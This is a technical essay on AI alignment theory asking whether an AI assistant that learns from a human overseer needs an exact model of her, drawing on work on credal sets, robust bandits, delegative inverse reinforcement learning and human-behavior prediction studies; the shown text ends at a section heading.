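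If a brain performs 10^15 operations per second and simulating a candidate editor takes as much computation as a brain, a machine with 100,000 times that computing power can run 100,000 candidates at once. That covers only about 17 bits of uncertainty. If people differed in just 17 yes-or-no respects, there would be about 131,000 possible combinations, slightly more than the machine could run. Each doubling of the hardware adds one bit. Running a separate candidate for each of the roughly 8 billion people alive would cover about 33 bits and require a machine 80,000 times larger still. Covering the 100 yes-or-no differences considered earlier would require about 10^45 operations per second.

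If the learner has room for 100,000 candidates, the designer can't safely set α below one in 100,000. To keep the true editor under consideration with a probability of 99.9%, her starting weight then has to be at least one in a hundred. Cohen and colleagues suggest reaching that weight by first letting the demonstrator act many times in a row, then using the updated weights as the new prior. This is quick if a large share of the wrong models fail early, and slow if they fail one at a time. This first phase requires data and also has the same computing problem, because the learner has to score the many candidates it will discard.

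A learner can sometimes avoid running candidates one by one. In the travel agency, it can track half a million possible agents with 36 numbers, three for each of the 12 probabilities, because evidence about one client's taste for Michelin stars doesn't affect the other probabilities. If people could be split into independent parts like this, the limit of 17 bits would not apply. But the editor's liking for short letters may depend on the client, her mood and what she read yesterday, and then the parts can't be learned separately.

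### Searching for one good model

Neural networks avoid the list in a different way. The network predicts the editor's choices on a batch of letters, and a formula measures how far off the predictions were. The training program then uses calculus to find, for all of the network's parameters at once, which way a small change would reduce the error. This takes only a few times as much computation as making the predictions. The program nudges every parameter that way and repeats with more letters. Nearly all of the machine's capacity can go into this one model.

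This gives up the set of weighted rival hypotheses. Christiano remarked in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* that training a network seems analogous to searching for the single most probable hypothesis. Cohen pointed out that if the true hypothesis starts with weight w, the error bound grows with the logarithm of 1/w for a learner that averages over all its hypotheses, but with 1/w itself for one that follows only its current top hypothesis. For a true hypothesis with a weight of 2^(−100) and an editor who chooses without randomness, the first bound is 100 mistakes and the second is about 10^30. The second is so large because each mistake might eliminate only the current top hypothesis, and up to 1/w hypotheses can start with at least as much weight as the true one.

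Even the weaker bound assumes that the search finds the favorite, which training does not guarantee. A network may be large enough that some setting of its parameters expresses the editor's exact policy, so its class contains her, but training may never reach that setting. With only a single model, the assistant also loses the disagreement between models that signals when to ask.

Kosoy had some ideas for getting that signal back. One is to train many networks from different random starting points. Another is to train a second network that must make the opposite prediction, and to compare how easily the two learn. If a network that predicts the editor will reject a draft fits her past choices as easily as one that predicts she will approve it, the assistant has good reason to ask her. Kosoy added that she was still nowhere near a solution.

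### A more capable learner need not be larger

An AI can outperform the editor at everything she does and still be too small to contain an exact model of her. Carlsmith notes that the most efficient way to perform a task may not resemble how the brain does it. He compares his method to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough for a bridge but not the minimum number needed. Suppose an AI does the editor's work with a tenth of the computation her brain uses. If an exact model of her needs as much computation as her brain, the AI cannot run that model in the time she takes to decide.

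The figure of 10^15 is also for a system that performs tasks as well as a generic human brain, while an exact model has to reproduce one particular person, including her slips. Carlsmith reports Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates of the computation needed to copy a brain at different levels of detail. These run from 10^15 operations per second to 10^43, for a copy that tracks the random behavior of single molecules. Most participants at a workshop on the subject seemed to expect the requirement to lie between 10^18 and 10^25. If it is 10^25, the machine that was going to run 100,000 candidates would need more than a day to simulate one second of one person.

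In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) write that nobody knows which biological details a faithful copy of a brain needs. They also find that memory and the speed of connections between processors now limit simulations of mammal brains more than raw processing power does. They distinguish a simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs. An exact model of the editor only has to be a simulation, because only her probabilities matter, but it has to be right in every situation. Their example of a simulation that falls short is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up.

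The roundworm *C. elegans* shows that computing power alone isn't enough to model an animal accurately. It has 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986. At the rate per neuron that Carlsmith's figure implies for humans, simulating them would take about three million operations per second, which any phone can manage. Yet Carlsmith found in 2020 that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like a real one across a wide range of situations, and the models that Zanichelli and colleagues describe five years later reproduce specific behaviors.

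The learner also has to stay larger than the overseer, and overseers can grow. Suppose a publishing house with 1,000 employees now makes the editor's decisions, and any employee's thinking can affect the result. The machine that had room for 100,000 people now has room for 100 such houses, which is less than 7 bits. If the editor consults a copy of the assistant before each decision, an exact model of how she decides has to include that copy, which puts the assistant in Bob's position.

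A complete record of the advice she gets would also remove this difficulty, but only for decisions on which she has already received the advice. To predict her decision about a letter next month, the assistant also has to predict what her advisers will tell her.

### Whether any program could reproduce a person

Everything so far assumes that some program, however large, could give the editor's probabilities. Landgrebe and Smith deny this in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). They argue that the way people behave in conversation cannot be modelled mathematically, so no program can implement such a model. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they compare the best a machine could do to a weather forecast, which reproduces the weather only in part. They are writing about human-level AI, but if they are right, no learner of any size can have an exact model of the editor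 among its hypotheses.

Their reason is that a human is a complex system in a technical sense. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) restates the argument and emphasizes the claim that such systems are not ergodic. In an ergodic process, averages over a long enough record settle and describe the future as well as the past. The editor's averages may never settle, because a new client or a scandal can change how she judges every later letter.

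Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, answers that Landgrebe and Smith conflate the claim that nobody currently has a mathematical method for fully modeling complex systems with the claim that no such method can exist. They assert the second but support it with the first, and they offer no proof comparable to the one showing that no program can decide for every program whether it will halt. They rely on the authority of Feynman and Heisenberg to claim that the necessary mathematical revolution is impossible. Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus either.

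Rapaport seems right that they have not shown an exact model to be impossible. A lack of ergodicity makes it risky to extrapolate from averages, but a learner with the true policy among its hypotheses doesn't depend on averages. The halving argument limits its mistakes in whatever order the letters arrive. The claim about conversation is also less plausible now that language models can talk at length about almost anything, but their success does not show that a program could match a particular person exactly.

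Rapaport offers less help on that narrower point. Landgrebe and Smith insist that a model would have to capture individual people, not just general types. Rapaport objects that human-level AI only has to come within the range of human ability and doesn't need to copy anyone in particular. But an exact model of an overseer is a copy of a particular person, at least in its behavior. His other answer is that all models leave something out, including the ones people use to get around in the world, and that a partial model may be good enough.

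## The case that a learner can do without an exact model

A hypothesis about the editor can be true without describing her completely. The hypothesis that she approves at least nine safe drafts in ten doesn't describe her moods or how she handles riskier drafts, so nothing she does with riskier drafts can refute it. Some guarantees about learning only require the learner to have a true hypothesis of this partial kind, even if none of its hypotheses gives her exact probabilities.

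### Hypotheses that leave something open

On AXRP, Kosoy illustrated the idea with an endless sequence of bits. Suppose every even-numbered bit is zero, and the odd-numbered bits follow no rule that the learner could compute. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis is a single probability distribution, so it has to assign probabilities to the odd bits too. Kosoy instead treats the set of all distributions that make the even bits zero with probability one as a single hypothesis. In some of these distributions the odd bits are fair coin flips, in others they spell out the digits of pi, and in others no program can produce them.

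This is an example of a credal set, which Kosoy and Pathak (2026) define in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* as a nonempty, closed and convex set of probability distributions. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its members, and closed if it includes its boundary. For a single yes-or-no event, a credal set is an interval, such as all the probabilities from 0.3 to 0.45. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), models of this type have a long history.

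A Bayesian can't get the same effect by spreading a prior over all the distributions in the set, because their average is again a single distribution, which gives definite probabilities for the odd bits. For instance, a Bayesian that treats the odd bits as tosses of a coin with an unknown bias has the same trouble as the coin predictor when those bits come in runs of doubling length. The credal set allows for every sequence of odd bits, including that one.

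Credal sets can also get around irreflexivity. To test the hypothesis about the even bits, the learner only has to check whether they are zero, which takes almost no computation. The set can contain the true distribution even if that distribution needs far more computation than the learner has.

### Choosing for the worst case

Suppose the assistant sends the editor either a safe draft or a bold draft of each letter. An approved safe draft is worth 10 points, an approved bold draft is worth 20, and a rejected draft is worth nothing. The assistant knows that, whatever has happened before, the editor approves a safe draft with probability at least 90%. It assumes nothing about bold drafts. Its credal set therefore contains every policy that meets the 90% condition, including the editor's, though the assistant doesn't know which one is hers.

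The usual rule for acting on a credal set is to pick the action with the highest average score in the worst case. In the worst case, a safe draft averages 0.9 × 10 = 9 points and a bold draft averages 0 × 20 = 0, so the assistant sends the safe one.

A Bayesian has to assign probabilities to the approval rates it doesn't know. Suppose it considers all rates from 90% to 100% equally likely for safe drafts, and all rates from 0% to 100% equally likely for bold ones. The average rates are 95% and 50%, so it expects 9.5 points from a safe draft and 10 from a bold one, and sends the bold one.

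This is often harmless. If the editor rejects that first bold draft, the Bayesian's estimate for bold drafts drops to one third. That makes them worth 6.7 points, so it switches to safe drafts after losing one letter. As long as she approves bold drafts at a steady rate, the Bayesian should do about as well as the cautious assistant in the long run, or better.

The Bayesian can do much worse if the editor doesn't approve bold drafts at a steady rate. Suppose she marks both drafts of every letter, so the assistant always learns what she thought of the bold one, and suppose it estimates that she approves 90% of safe drafts. It then sends a bold draft whenever its estimate for bold drafts is above 45%. For some sequence of verdicts, she rejects the bold draft whenever the assistant sends it and likes it whenever the assistant doesn't. Each rejection lowers the estimate and each approval raises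 it, so it hovers around 45%. In the long run, the assistant sends bold drafts for 55% of the letters and earns nothing from them. It averages 9 points on each of the other 45%, for which it sends safe drafts. That comes to about 4 points per letter overall, while an assistant that chooses for the worst case still averages 9.

That editor is contrived, and a Bayesian with a different prior could do well on the same verdicts. The worst-case choice has an advantage because its 9 points don't depend on how contrived she is.

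In this example the assistant already knows the property. Usually a learner has to find out which of several properties is true, and it starts with a prior over credal sets. Kosoy and Pathak measure its success by its regret. Let V* be the highest average reward that an agent could guarantee if it knew the true credal hypothesis but not what the editor would do within it. If the 90% condition is the true hypothesis, V* is 9. The regret after T letters is

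R_T = T × V* − (expected total reward)

If regret grows more slowly than T, the average reward per letter eventually gets arbitrarily close to V* or exceeds it. Unlike an agnostic learner, this kind of learner still needs one of its hypotheses to be true.

Updating a credal set by applying Bayes' rule to each of its distributions separately can make an agent abandon its own plan, as Kosoy pointed out on AXRP. A plan with the best worst case hedges across everything that might happen. After something has happened, the separate updates discard the other possibilities, and with them the reason for the hedge. Kosoy and Appel solved this by attaching two numbers to each distribution. One tracks how probable the distribution made the events so far, and the other records the value it would have given in the cases that did not occur.

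### An advisor who is approximately rational

A designer can also make assumptions about how well the overseer chooses. In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy considers an agent that doesn't know how its environment works or what is valuable in it. An advisor knows both, and the agent can let her act in its place at any step. This helps it avoid traps, which are actions that do permanent damage. An assistant that learned only by trial and error might have to send a letter to find out that it would ruin the firm.

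*My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* gives a simple account of a later version. The human avoids traps and at least sometimes takes the best action. The AI only takes actions it is fairly confident the human could take in the same situation, and it delegates less and less over time.

In the original version, the advisor can make mistakes but has to be approximately rational. A parameter β measures how rational she is. Kosoy proves that if one of the agent's hypotheses is true and β grows faster than t^(2/3), where t is the agent's planning horizon, a Bayesian agent obtains nearly all the attainable value as t grows.

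A reader's comment under the proof explains the exponent. The agent acts alone if it expects to lose less than t^(−1/x)/β by doing so, where x is a number still to be chosen, and otherwise it delegates. Over about t steps, it loses up to t^(1−1/x)/β in total from acting alone. It delegates at most about t^(2/x) times and loses about 1/β each time because the advisor isn't perfect, for a total of about t^(2/x)/β. The two totals are equal when x = 3. Each is then about t^(2/3)/β, which shrinks to zero only if β grows faster than t^(2/3).

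Ignoring constant factors, an agent with a horizon of a million steps delegates about 10,000 times, or once every hundred steps. If the advisor could fall into a trap at any delegation, her chance of doing so each time would have to be far below one in 10,000. The condition is easier to meet when each reward depends only on the latest action and observation, so that nothing has lasting consequences. It is then enough for her to favor, to some fixed degree, actions with a higher next reward.

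The proof also allows for an advisor who becomes "corrupt", for example because somebody manipulates her or sabotages her connection to the agent. It assumes that the agent can avoid this for a long time without giving up much, and that the advisor acts as if the agent would behave in the worst possible way after any corruption. Kosoy herself calls the assumption about the advisor "still unrealistically strong".

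This theorem doesn't require the advisor to be perfect, but it still requires the agent's hypotheses to include an exact model of her, so it solves less of the original problem than it may seem to.

### Knowing what counts as a good letter

The assistant doesn't need an exact model of the editor if it only has to learn which letters are acceptable. Suppose the editor answers requests herself, and the assistant learns from her replies. Each request may have millions of acceptable replies, and she writes one of them. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) separate the standard that makes a reply acceptable from the way a person chooses among acceptable replies. They assume the true standard is in a known finite class R, and they allow the person's policy to be anything.

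Suppose the editor's replies are always acceptable and the requests arrive independently from one source. After m examples, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the assistant's replies to new requests are unacceptable at most this share of the time:

(16 log|R| + 12 log(2/δ)) / m

About 8,200 examples are enough for a million candidate standards, an error rate of 5% and a 1% risk of an unlucky sample (using base-2 logarithms). This figure doesn't depend on the number of possible replies or on how the editor chooses among them. If she sometimes writes a poor reply, the assistant can still come close to her average quality, but the gap may shrink only in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of examples.

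The method gives every candidate standard an initial weight of 1. For each request, the assistant writes the reply that meets the greatest total weight of standards. It then sees the editor's reply, but it doesn't find out whether its own was acceptable. It deletes every standard that her reply fails, and it doubles the weight of every standard that her reply meets but its own fails.

The total weight never rises, because the assistant chose the reply with the most weight behind it, so the standards it doubles had no more combined weight than the ones it deletes. But the weight of the true standard doubles whenever the assistant writes something unacceptable. After M such mistakes that weight is 2^M, which can't exceed the starting total of a million, so the assistant makes at most 19 mistakes. A Bayesian with a one-in-a-million prior weight on the editor's exact rule has the same limit,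 yet none of the assistant's hypotheses specifies which reply she will write.

A more common way to learn from examples is likelihood maximization, which picks the policy that makes the examples most probable. Joshi and colleagues prove that it can fail in this setting. Suppose one standard accepts only formal replies, and another accepts casual ones too. The strict standard is correct, so the editor always writes formally, and her replies fit both standards. Suppose also that the assistant considers every policy that obeys at least one of the standards. A maximum-likelihood policy must then copy her on the requests in the examples, but it can reply casually to all the others. When almost every request is new, no number of examples prevents this. With the weighting method, the assistant writes formal replies, because these satisfy both standards.

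Allowing each standard only one policy, one that chooses evenly among the replies the standard accepts, doesn't help. Suppose the true standard accepts 101 replies to a request and a false one accepts 100. They share only one reply, which the editor always writes. Its probability is 1/100 under the false standard and 1/101 under the true one. Likelihood maximization therefore picks the false standard, and 99% of the assistant's replies are unacceptable.

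Joshi and colleagues also give a case in which the assistant can satisfy the editor perfectly but can never model her. If every reply to every request is acceptable, the assistant succeeds without any examples. But with infinitely many possible requests, no number of examples would let it match her probability of choosing each reply.

The method keeps a separate weight for each standard, so a very large class of standards requires as much computation as a very long list of candidate editors.

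### Knowing what the overseer believes

Lang and Forré show how a learner can use feedback from an evaluator who is wrong about what she is judging. They assume that the value of a piece of work is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the evaluator likes it. Her score is the same weighted sum, but over the features she believes the work has. A learner that knows these beliefs can infer her weights from her scores.

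In one of their examples, an evaluator scores four pieces of computer code. The relevant features are security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One piece has a vulnerability, but she doesn't see any in the four pieces. Her scores determine her weights for the other three features but are consistent with any weight for vulnerabilities, including a positive one, so a learner could conclude that she likes vulnerable code.

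The remedy is to add a fifth piece with a vulnerability she does notice. Suppose she gives it −4, and gives 1 to a piece that looks the same to her apart from the vulnerability. Her weight for vulnerabilities must then be −5. This works even if the piece that got 1 is the one whose vulnerability she missed, because the learner knows what she believed about it.

Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the overseer's feedback determines the true value of everything she might have to judge. They prove that the learner can do without her exact belief model if it has another complete model that covers hers, meaning that for any weights in her model, the other model has weights that produce the same true values and the same scores. Any weights in the covering model that fit her feedback then give the true values.

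Suppose the overseer thinks of simplicity as one feature, the sum of how short the code is and how few branches it has. A model that treats these as two features covers hers, since it can give both the same weight. But that model may need more scored examples to be complete, because the examples also have to rule out unequal weights. Lang and Forré prove in general that a covering model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one.

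With this theorem, a learner can recover the evaluator's values, which it may need more than her policy. The theorem assumes that her values add up across features and that the learner knows her scores without error. Lang and Forré suggest that the internal features of large pretrained AI models could provide a covering model, but they describe this as a preliminary proposal.

### The property has to be true, and useful

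Each of these results still depends on an assumption being true. If the editor approves only 85% of safe drafts, the hypothesis that the editor approves at least 90% is false, and the guarantee of 9 points no longer holds. Kosoy said on AXRP that an agent will learn a property if the real world is in one of its sets. Joshi and colleagues need their class to contain the true standard, and Lang and Forré need a model that covers the true one.

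This is a concession, but it requires much less than an exact model does. A designer who doubts the 90% can assume 80% instead, which lowers the guarantee from 9 points to 8. With no assumption, the hypothesis is true of everybody and the guarantee is zero. An exact model can't be relaxed this way, because it has to give the right probability in every situation. Even the 80% condition is demanding, because it has to hold after every possible history, including ones in which the editor is ill or somebody else has taken over her account.

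A worst-case choice can also be too cautious. If the editor would approve every bold draft, the assistant could score 20 points per letter, but it scores at most 10 by sending safe ones. If she marks only the drafts it sends, it never learns that she would approve the bold ones. Its regret doesn't include the loss, because regret is measured only against what the true hypothesis guarantees. Kosoy acknowledged that the approach is "sort of pessimistic", as if the agent were playing against an opponent.

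More specific hypotheses make the agent bolder. Suppose the assistant also considers the hypothesis that the editor approves at least 80% of bold drafts and 90% of safe ones, and gives it a prior weight of w. According to Kosoy, such an agent averages the worst cases of its hypotheses, weighted by its prior. A safe draft is still worth 9 points, but a bold draft is now worth 16w, so the assistant sends a bold one if w is above 9/16. However, a more specific hypothesis is also more likely to be false.

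### When robust learning is feasible

A learner may have a suitable property among its hypotheses and still be unable to use it in a reasonable time. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* raised the possibility that learning with credal sets is computationally intractable. Kosoy replied that tractable algorithms exist for some simple special cases. Kosoy and Pathak have now proved that a richer special case is tractable and that several small extensions of it are not.

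In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and sees only the outcome of the arm it picked. In a robust bandit, a hypothesis assigns each arm a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions over outcomes, and an adversary can choose any distribution from the true set. This is manageable with few arms, such as a safe draft and a bold one, because efficient algorithms for playing against an adversary already exist. It gets harder when the arms are combinations of many features and the learner can't try them one by one.

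In the tractable case, the arms are points in one ball and the outcomes are points in another. Both balls can have many dimensions, and the reward is a linear function of the arm and the outcome. Each hypothesis relates the average outcome y to the arm x by linear equations, Cy + Bx + d = 0, which may not fully determine y. Suppose the average outcome is a point (y₁, y₂) in a disc of radius 1, the reward is y₁ + y₂, and the true hypothesis fixes only y₁. If one arm has y₁ = 0.6, y₂ can be anywhere from −0.8 to 0.8, and the worst-case reward is −0.2. If a second arm has y₁ = 0.8, y₂ can be anywhere from −0.6 to 0.6, and the worst-case reward is 0.2, so the second arm is the better choice.

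The learner doesn't know the equations, so it keeps an ellipsoid that summarizes the combinations of arms and average outcomes it has seen. It picks the arm with the best worst-case reward, using a penalty that makes outcomes far outside the ellipsoid count for less. It repeats that arm until the average outcome strays too far from the ellipsoid, then enlarges the ellipsoid to account for it. The number of enlargements grows only with the logarithm of T.

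Kosoy and Pathak prove that this learner runs in polynomial time and that its regret grows roughly as √T, so a hundred times as many rounds bring about ten times as much regret. The proof requires that the set of solutions to the equations never come too close to touching the outcome ball only at its edge. No learner can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors, because the problem includes ordinary linear bandits, which were already known to have this limit.

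Any one of these changes makes the problem NP-hard:

- The outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball. A simplex is the set of all ways to divide a total of one among a fixed list of items.
- The arms form a shape with flat faces and corners, such as a cube.
- The coefficients of the outcome in the equations depend on the arm.

For each of the three changes, an efficient learner whose regret grew as T raised to a power less than one would yield an efficient randomized algorithm for every problem in NP. Few computer scientists think such an algorithm exists. In all three cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the true hypothesis is known.

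The simplex is a natural way to represent an overseer's choices, since her probabilities of approving, rejecting or returning a draft add up to one. But in the hardness proof, the number of outcomes grows with the size of the problem, so the proof doesn't apply to an overseer who only gives those three verdicts.

Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem that reverses the earlier example with two clique functions. The best arm is easy to find once the hypothesis is known, but the hypothesis class is hard to learn. The hidden hypothesis is a group of k nodes, and the best arm is to name that group. After every guess, the adversary shows the learner the same network, in which the hidden group is a clique, meaning that all its nodes link to each other. The reward is the share of pairs in the guessed group that have a link. Any clique of k nodes in the network could be the hidden group, and a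 learner with low regret would have to find one, which is NP-hard.

These are worst-case results, and the hard instances are networks built for the proofs. Kosoy and Pathak leave open which other classes have efficient learners, so it is unclear whether a useful set of properties of a human overseer has one.

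## How much data it would take to single out one person

A learner can identify the editor's exact policy only if her behavior carries enough information to distinguish it from every other policy the learner considers plausible. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human behavior carries about 10 bits of information per second. In one of their examples, a fast typist copies 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Figures for other activities are of the same order, at about 5 bits per second for memorizing strings of zeros and ones, 10 for a professional playing the video game StarCraft, and 39 for speech.

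If the editor lives for 80 years and is awake for 16 hours a day, she has about 1.7 billion waking seconds. At 10 bits per second, a complete record of her behavior would contain about 1.7 × 10^10 bits, or 2 gigabytes.

The editor's brain can store far more information than the record of her behavior contains. Zheng and Meister multiply about 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons, by 5 bits each, enough to distinguish 32 strengths of connection. This gives 5 × 10^14 bits, about 30,000 times as much as the record. Another common estimate is one bit per synapse, which *Lost in translation* calls implausible because a synapse can probably hold more. Even at one bit, her brain could store about 6,000 times as much as the record. A learner that had to determine every synapse would therefore lack nearly all the information it needed, even after watching her from birth to death.

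The assistant sees much less than her whole life. Each verdict on a letter gives it at most one bit. If she judges 50 letters a day, 250 days a year, for 40 years, it collects at most 500,000 bits.

The 10 bits per second figure is controversial. It covers only differences that matter to the task, so Zheng and Meister treat the force of each keystroke as noise. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports an objection by Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who think that the unconscious control of movement carries most of a person's information. If they are right, a camera pointed at the editor's hands might collect far more than 10 bits per second. But most of the extra bits would describe how she moves rather than which letters she approves, and a learner would also need more information to model her movements exactly.

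### Why counting synapses is misleading

The larger problem with this count is that it measures the editor's synapses, when the learner needs her policy. Many different brains could produce the same policy, which may have a much shorter description than any of them. Zheng and Meister themselves call the synapse figure a vast overestimate because it assumes that every combination of connections would make a working brain.

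Biology provides evidence that a short description can produce a complicated brain. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, points out that the brain's wiring diagram is far too complex for the genome to spell out, so the genome must contain a compressed version. He calls this a "genomic bottleneck". Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, study the same compression in artificial neural networks. They note that much behavior survives the compression in animals. For example, a spider can build a web soon after birth.

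The human genome has about 3 × 10^9 bases, each one of four letters, so it contains at most 6 × 10^9 bits. Zheng and Meister assume that people take in and remember at most 10 bits per second, so a lifetime of experience adds about 3 × 10^10 bits for someone who lives for 100 years and never sleeps. The total, 3.6 × 10^10 bits, is only about twice the information in the editor's lifetime of behavior, which removes most of the 30,000-fold gap.

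This smaller total could also be too low. *Lost in translation* draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same figures. It argues that much of the brain's functional architecture must differ between people, because the genome can't specify 10^14 bits of wiring. Some of the differences come from experience, but others may come from chance events during development, which neither the genome nor a record of experience would reveal. If chance determined one in a thousand of the 5 × 10^14 synaptic bits in ways that affected the editor's choices, an exact description of her would need another 5 × 10^11 bits, about 30 times what her behavior could supply.

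The brain may also retain more information from experience than people can consciously report. The senses take in about 10^9 bits per second, so if the brain kept just one bit in a million, it would learn a hundred times faster than Zheng and Meister assume. They doubt that it keeps that much, and give the example of a kitten raised among vertical stripes, which sees edges only within a 40-degree range of orientations instead of the usual 180. If its visual system adapts perfectly, it has learned log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. This shows that a visible change in the brain can reflect very little information, but it is only one example, and nobody has measured how much the brain retains in total.

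It isn't even certain that synapses hold long-term memories. Cook (2026) lists several reasons for doubt in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*. For example, the hippocampus replaces most of its dendritic spines, the small bumps where many synapses sit, every two weeks, but memories can last for decades.

Christiano guessed that a human demonstrator would have a prior weight below 2^(−10^14). That would be about right if a learner needed one bit for every synapse. If the genome and conscious experience were enough to specify the person, the exponent would be thousands of times smaller. Current biology does not settle which is closer to the truth.

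### What a prior weight guarantees

For a Bayesian learner, the important quantity is w, the prior weight of the editor's true policy. Let P(x) be the probability that this policy gives to a complete record x of her choices, and let M(x) be the learner's own probability for the same record. M(x) is a weighted average over all the learner's hypotheses. One term of that average is w × P(x), and none of the others is negative, so

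M(x) ≥ w × P(x)

Taking negative logarithms of both sides gives

−ln M(x) ≤ −ln P(x) + ln(1/w)

The probabilities of successive choices multiply, so their negative logarithms, the log losses, add up to −ln M(x). The learner's total loss therefore exceeds the exact model's by at most ln(1/w), where w is the exact model's weight, however long the record is. If the exact model has a description of L bits and a weight of 2^(−L), this limit is L bits.

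The bound is useful when an editor's choices involve chance, because counting mistakes is then less informative. Suppose the assistant's forecast differs from her true probability of approving a letter by 10 percentage points. By Pinsker's inequality, the assistant's expected extra loss on that letter is at least 2 × 0.1², or 0.02. The expected number of letters with an error this large is therefore at most ln(1/w)/0.02. If w is 2^(−100), that is about 3,500 letters, or 70 working days at 50 letters a day. If her description is longer than about 14,400 bits, the limit exceeds the 500,000 letters of her career.

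The smaller of the two biological totals, 3.6 × 10^10 bits, is far larger than that, so for a learner with no other knowledge of people, the bound allows more extra loss than there is information in everything the editor will ever do. Sample bounds for finite classes fail in the same way. The learner may still do well within her lifetime, but neither kind of bound guarantees it.

### How data about other people helps

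A practical learner would start with people other than the editor. It could learn from millions of others, who share most of her genome and much of her language and culture.

Suppose the exact description of each person has a part that is common to everybody, with S bits, and a personal part with D bits. A learner that models N people together needs the common part only once. Its total extra loss is then at most S + N × D bits, which averages to

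S/N + D

bits per person. If S is 6 × 10^9 and the learner has data on a million people, the common part costs 6,000 bits per person. Even if S were 10^14, data on all 8 billion people alive would reduce it to 12,500. By the time the learner meets the editor, it has moved its weight toward hypotheses that get the common part right, so her true policy starts with a much larger w.

Other people's data also lower D, because the learner can estimate from them how common each personal trait is. A trait that half of all people have takes one bit to specify, and a trait that one in a million has takes about 20. But this only works for traits that some of the other people had and that their behavior revealed. Picking one person out of 8 billion takes 33 bits, but those bits identify the editor's policy only if the learner already has an exact model of all 8 billion people.

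So the amount of data the learner needs depends mostly on D, which no one has estimated directly. Experiments that measure how accurately trained models predict people give some indirect evidence.

### Centaur and the problem of randomness

In *Centaur* (2024), Binz, Akata and colleagues took Llama 3.1 70B, a language model already trained on a great deal of human writing, and trained it further on 160 psychological experiments, in which 60,092 participants made about 10.7 million choices. *Nature* published the work in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

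In the main test, Centaur predicted the choices of participants it had not trained on, using the instructions and each participant's earlier choices in the same experiment. Its average log loss was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for specialized models from cognitive science. A loss of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave a probability of 64% (e^(−0.44)) to the choice a person actually made, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialized models. Centaur also improved on Llama in new kinds of experiments, such as a set of logical reasoning problems where its loss was 1.65 and Llama's was 1.92.

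Critics have mostly objected to calling Centaur a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behavior without cognition, since it proposes no mechanisms and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that if only outputs count, a system that thinks and one that doesn't can get the same score. These are serious objections to Centaur as a theory of psychology, but not to its predictions. Without a mechanism, though, there is less reason to expect good predictions in situations unlike the training data.

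The score also doesn't show how close Centaur is to exact. Suppose every participant chose between two options and picked one with a probability of 84%. An exact model would predict that probability and still have an average loss of 0.44, so Centaur could not improve. If the participants' choices involved no randomness, an exact model would have a loss of zero, and Centaur would be far from exact. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to ask the same people the same questions again.

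### People's own consistency as a yardstick

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours about their lives and opinions. They then completed surveys and economic games, and repeated them two weeks later. A language model used the interviews to predict their answers.

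The project became known for an accuracy of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the model was 85% as accurate as the participants' own earlier answers at predicting their later ones, not that it got 85% of the answers right. When the model had only demographic facts about each person, the figure was about 70%.

Park and colleagues have since repeated the analysis with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. These are the results for the General Social Survey, which asks Americans about politics, religion, work and family:

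| Source of the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and the person's other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model, also trained on other participants' answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks apart | 79.5% |

On the scale that produced the 85%, the newer model reaches 92% with interviews and surveys together. But always guessing the most common answer, which requires no knowledge of the individual, already scores 75% on that scale, so measuring progress from there is more informative. The newer model closes two thirds of the 20-point gap between the most common answer and people's own consistency, and the smaller trained model closes nearly four fifths.

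The smaller model also shows how much other people's data can help. Before the extra training, it got 69.0% right with the same information about each person.

A model could reach 79.5% without being exact. Someone who gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20% of the time will repeat herself 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a model that always predicts her more likely answer will be right 80% of the time. If the two rounds of answers were independent and people's probabilities didn't change in between, an exact model would score at least 79.5% on this survey and at most the square root of 0.795, which is about 89%. The best result so far could therefore be 4 to 14 points short of an exact model's score.

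A small part of each interview provided most of the benefit. Participants spoke about 6,500 words each, or roughly 32,000 bits at one bit per character. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of the transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. This is encouraging for building a rough model of the editor, but less so for an exact one, because the other 26,000 bits added only about two points.

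The interviews and surveys did not help predict how people would play economic games for real money, such as dividing a sum with a stranger. Predictions based on them had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 using demographic facts alone and 0.28 for predicting the average choice every time. The participants' own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21.

### Digital twins on unfamiliar questions

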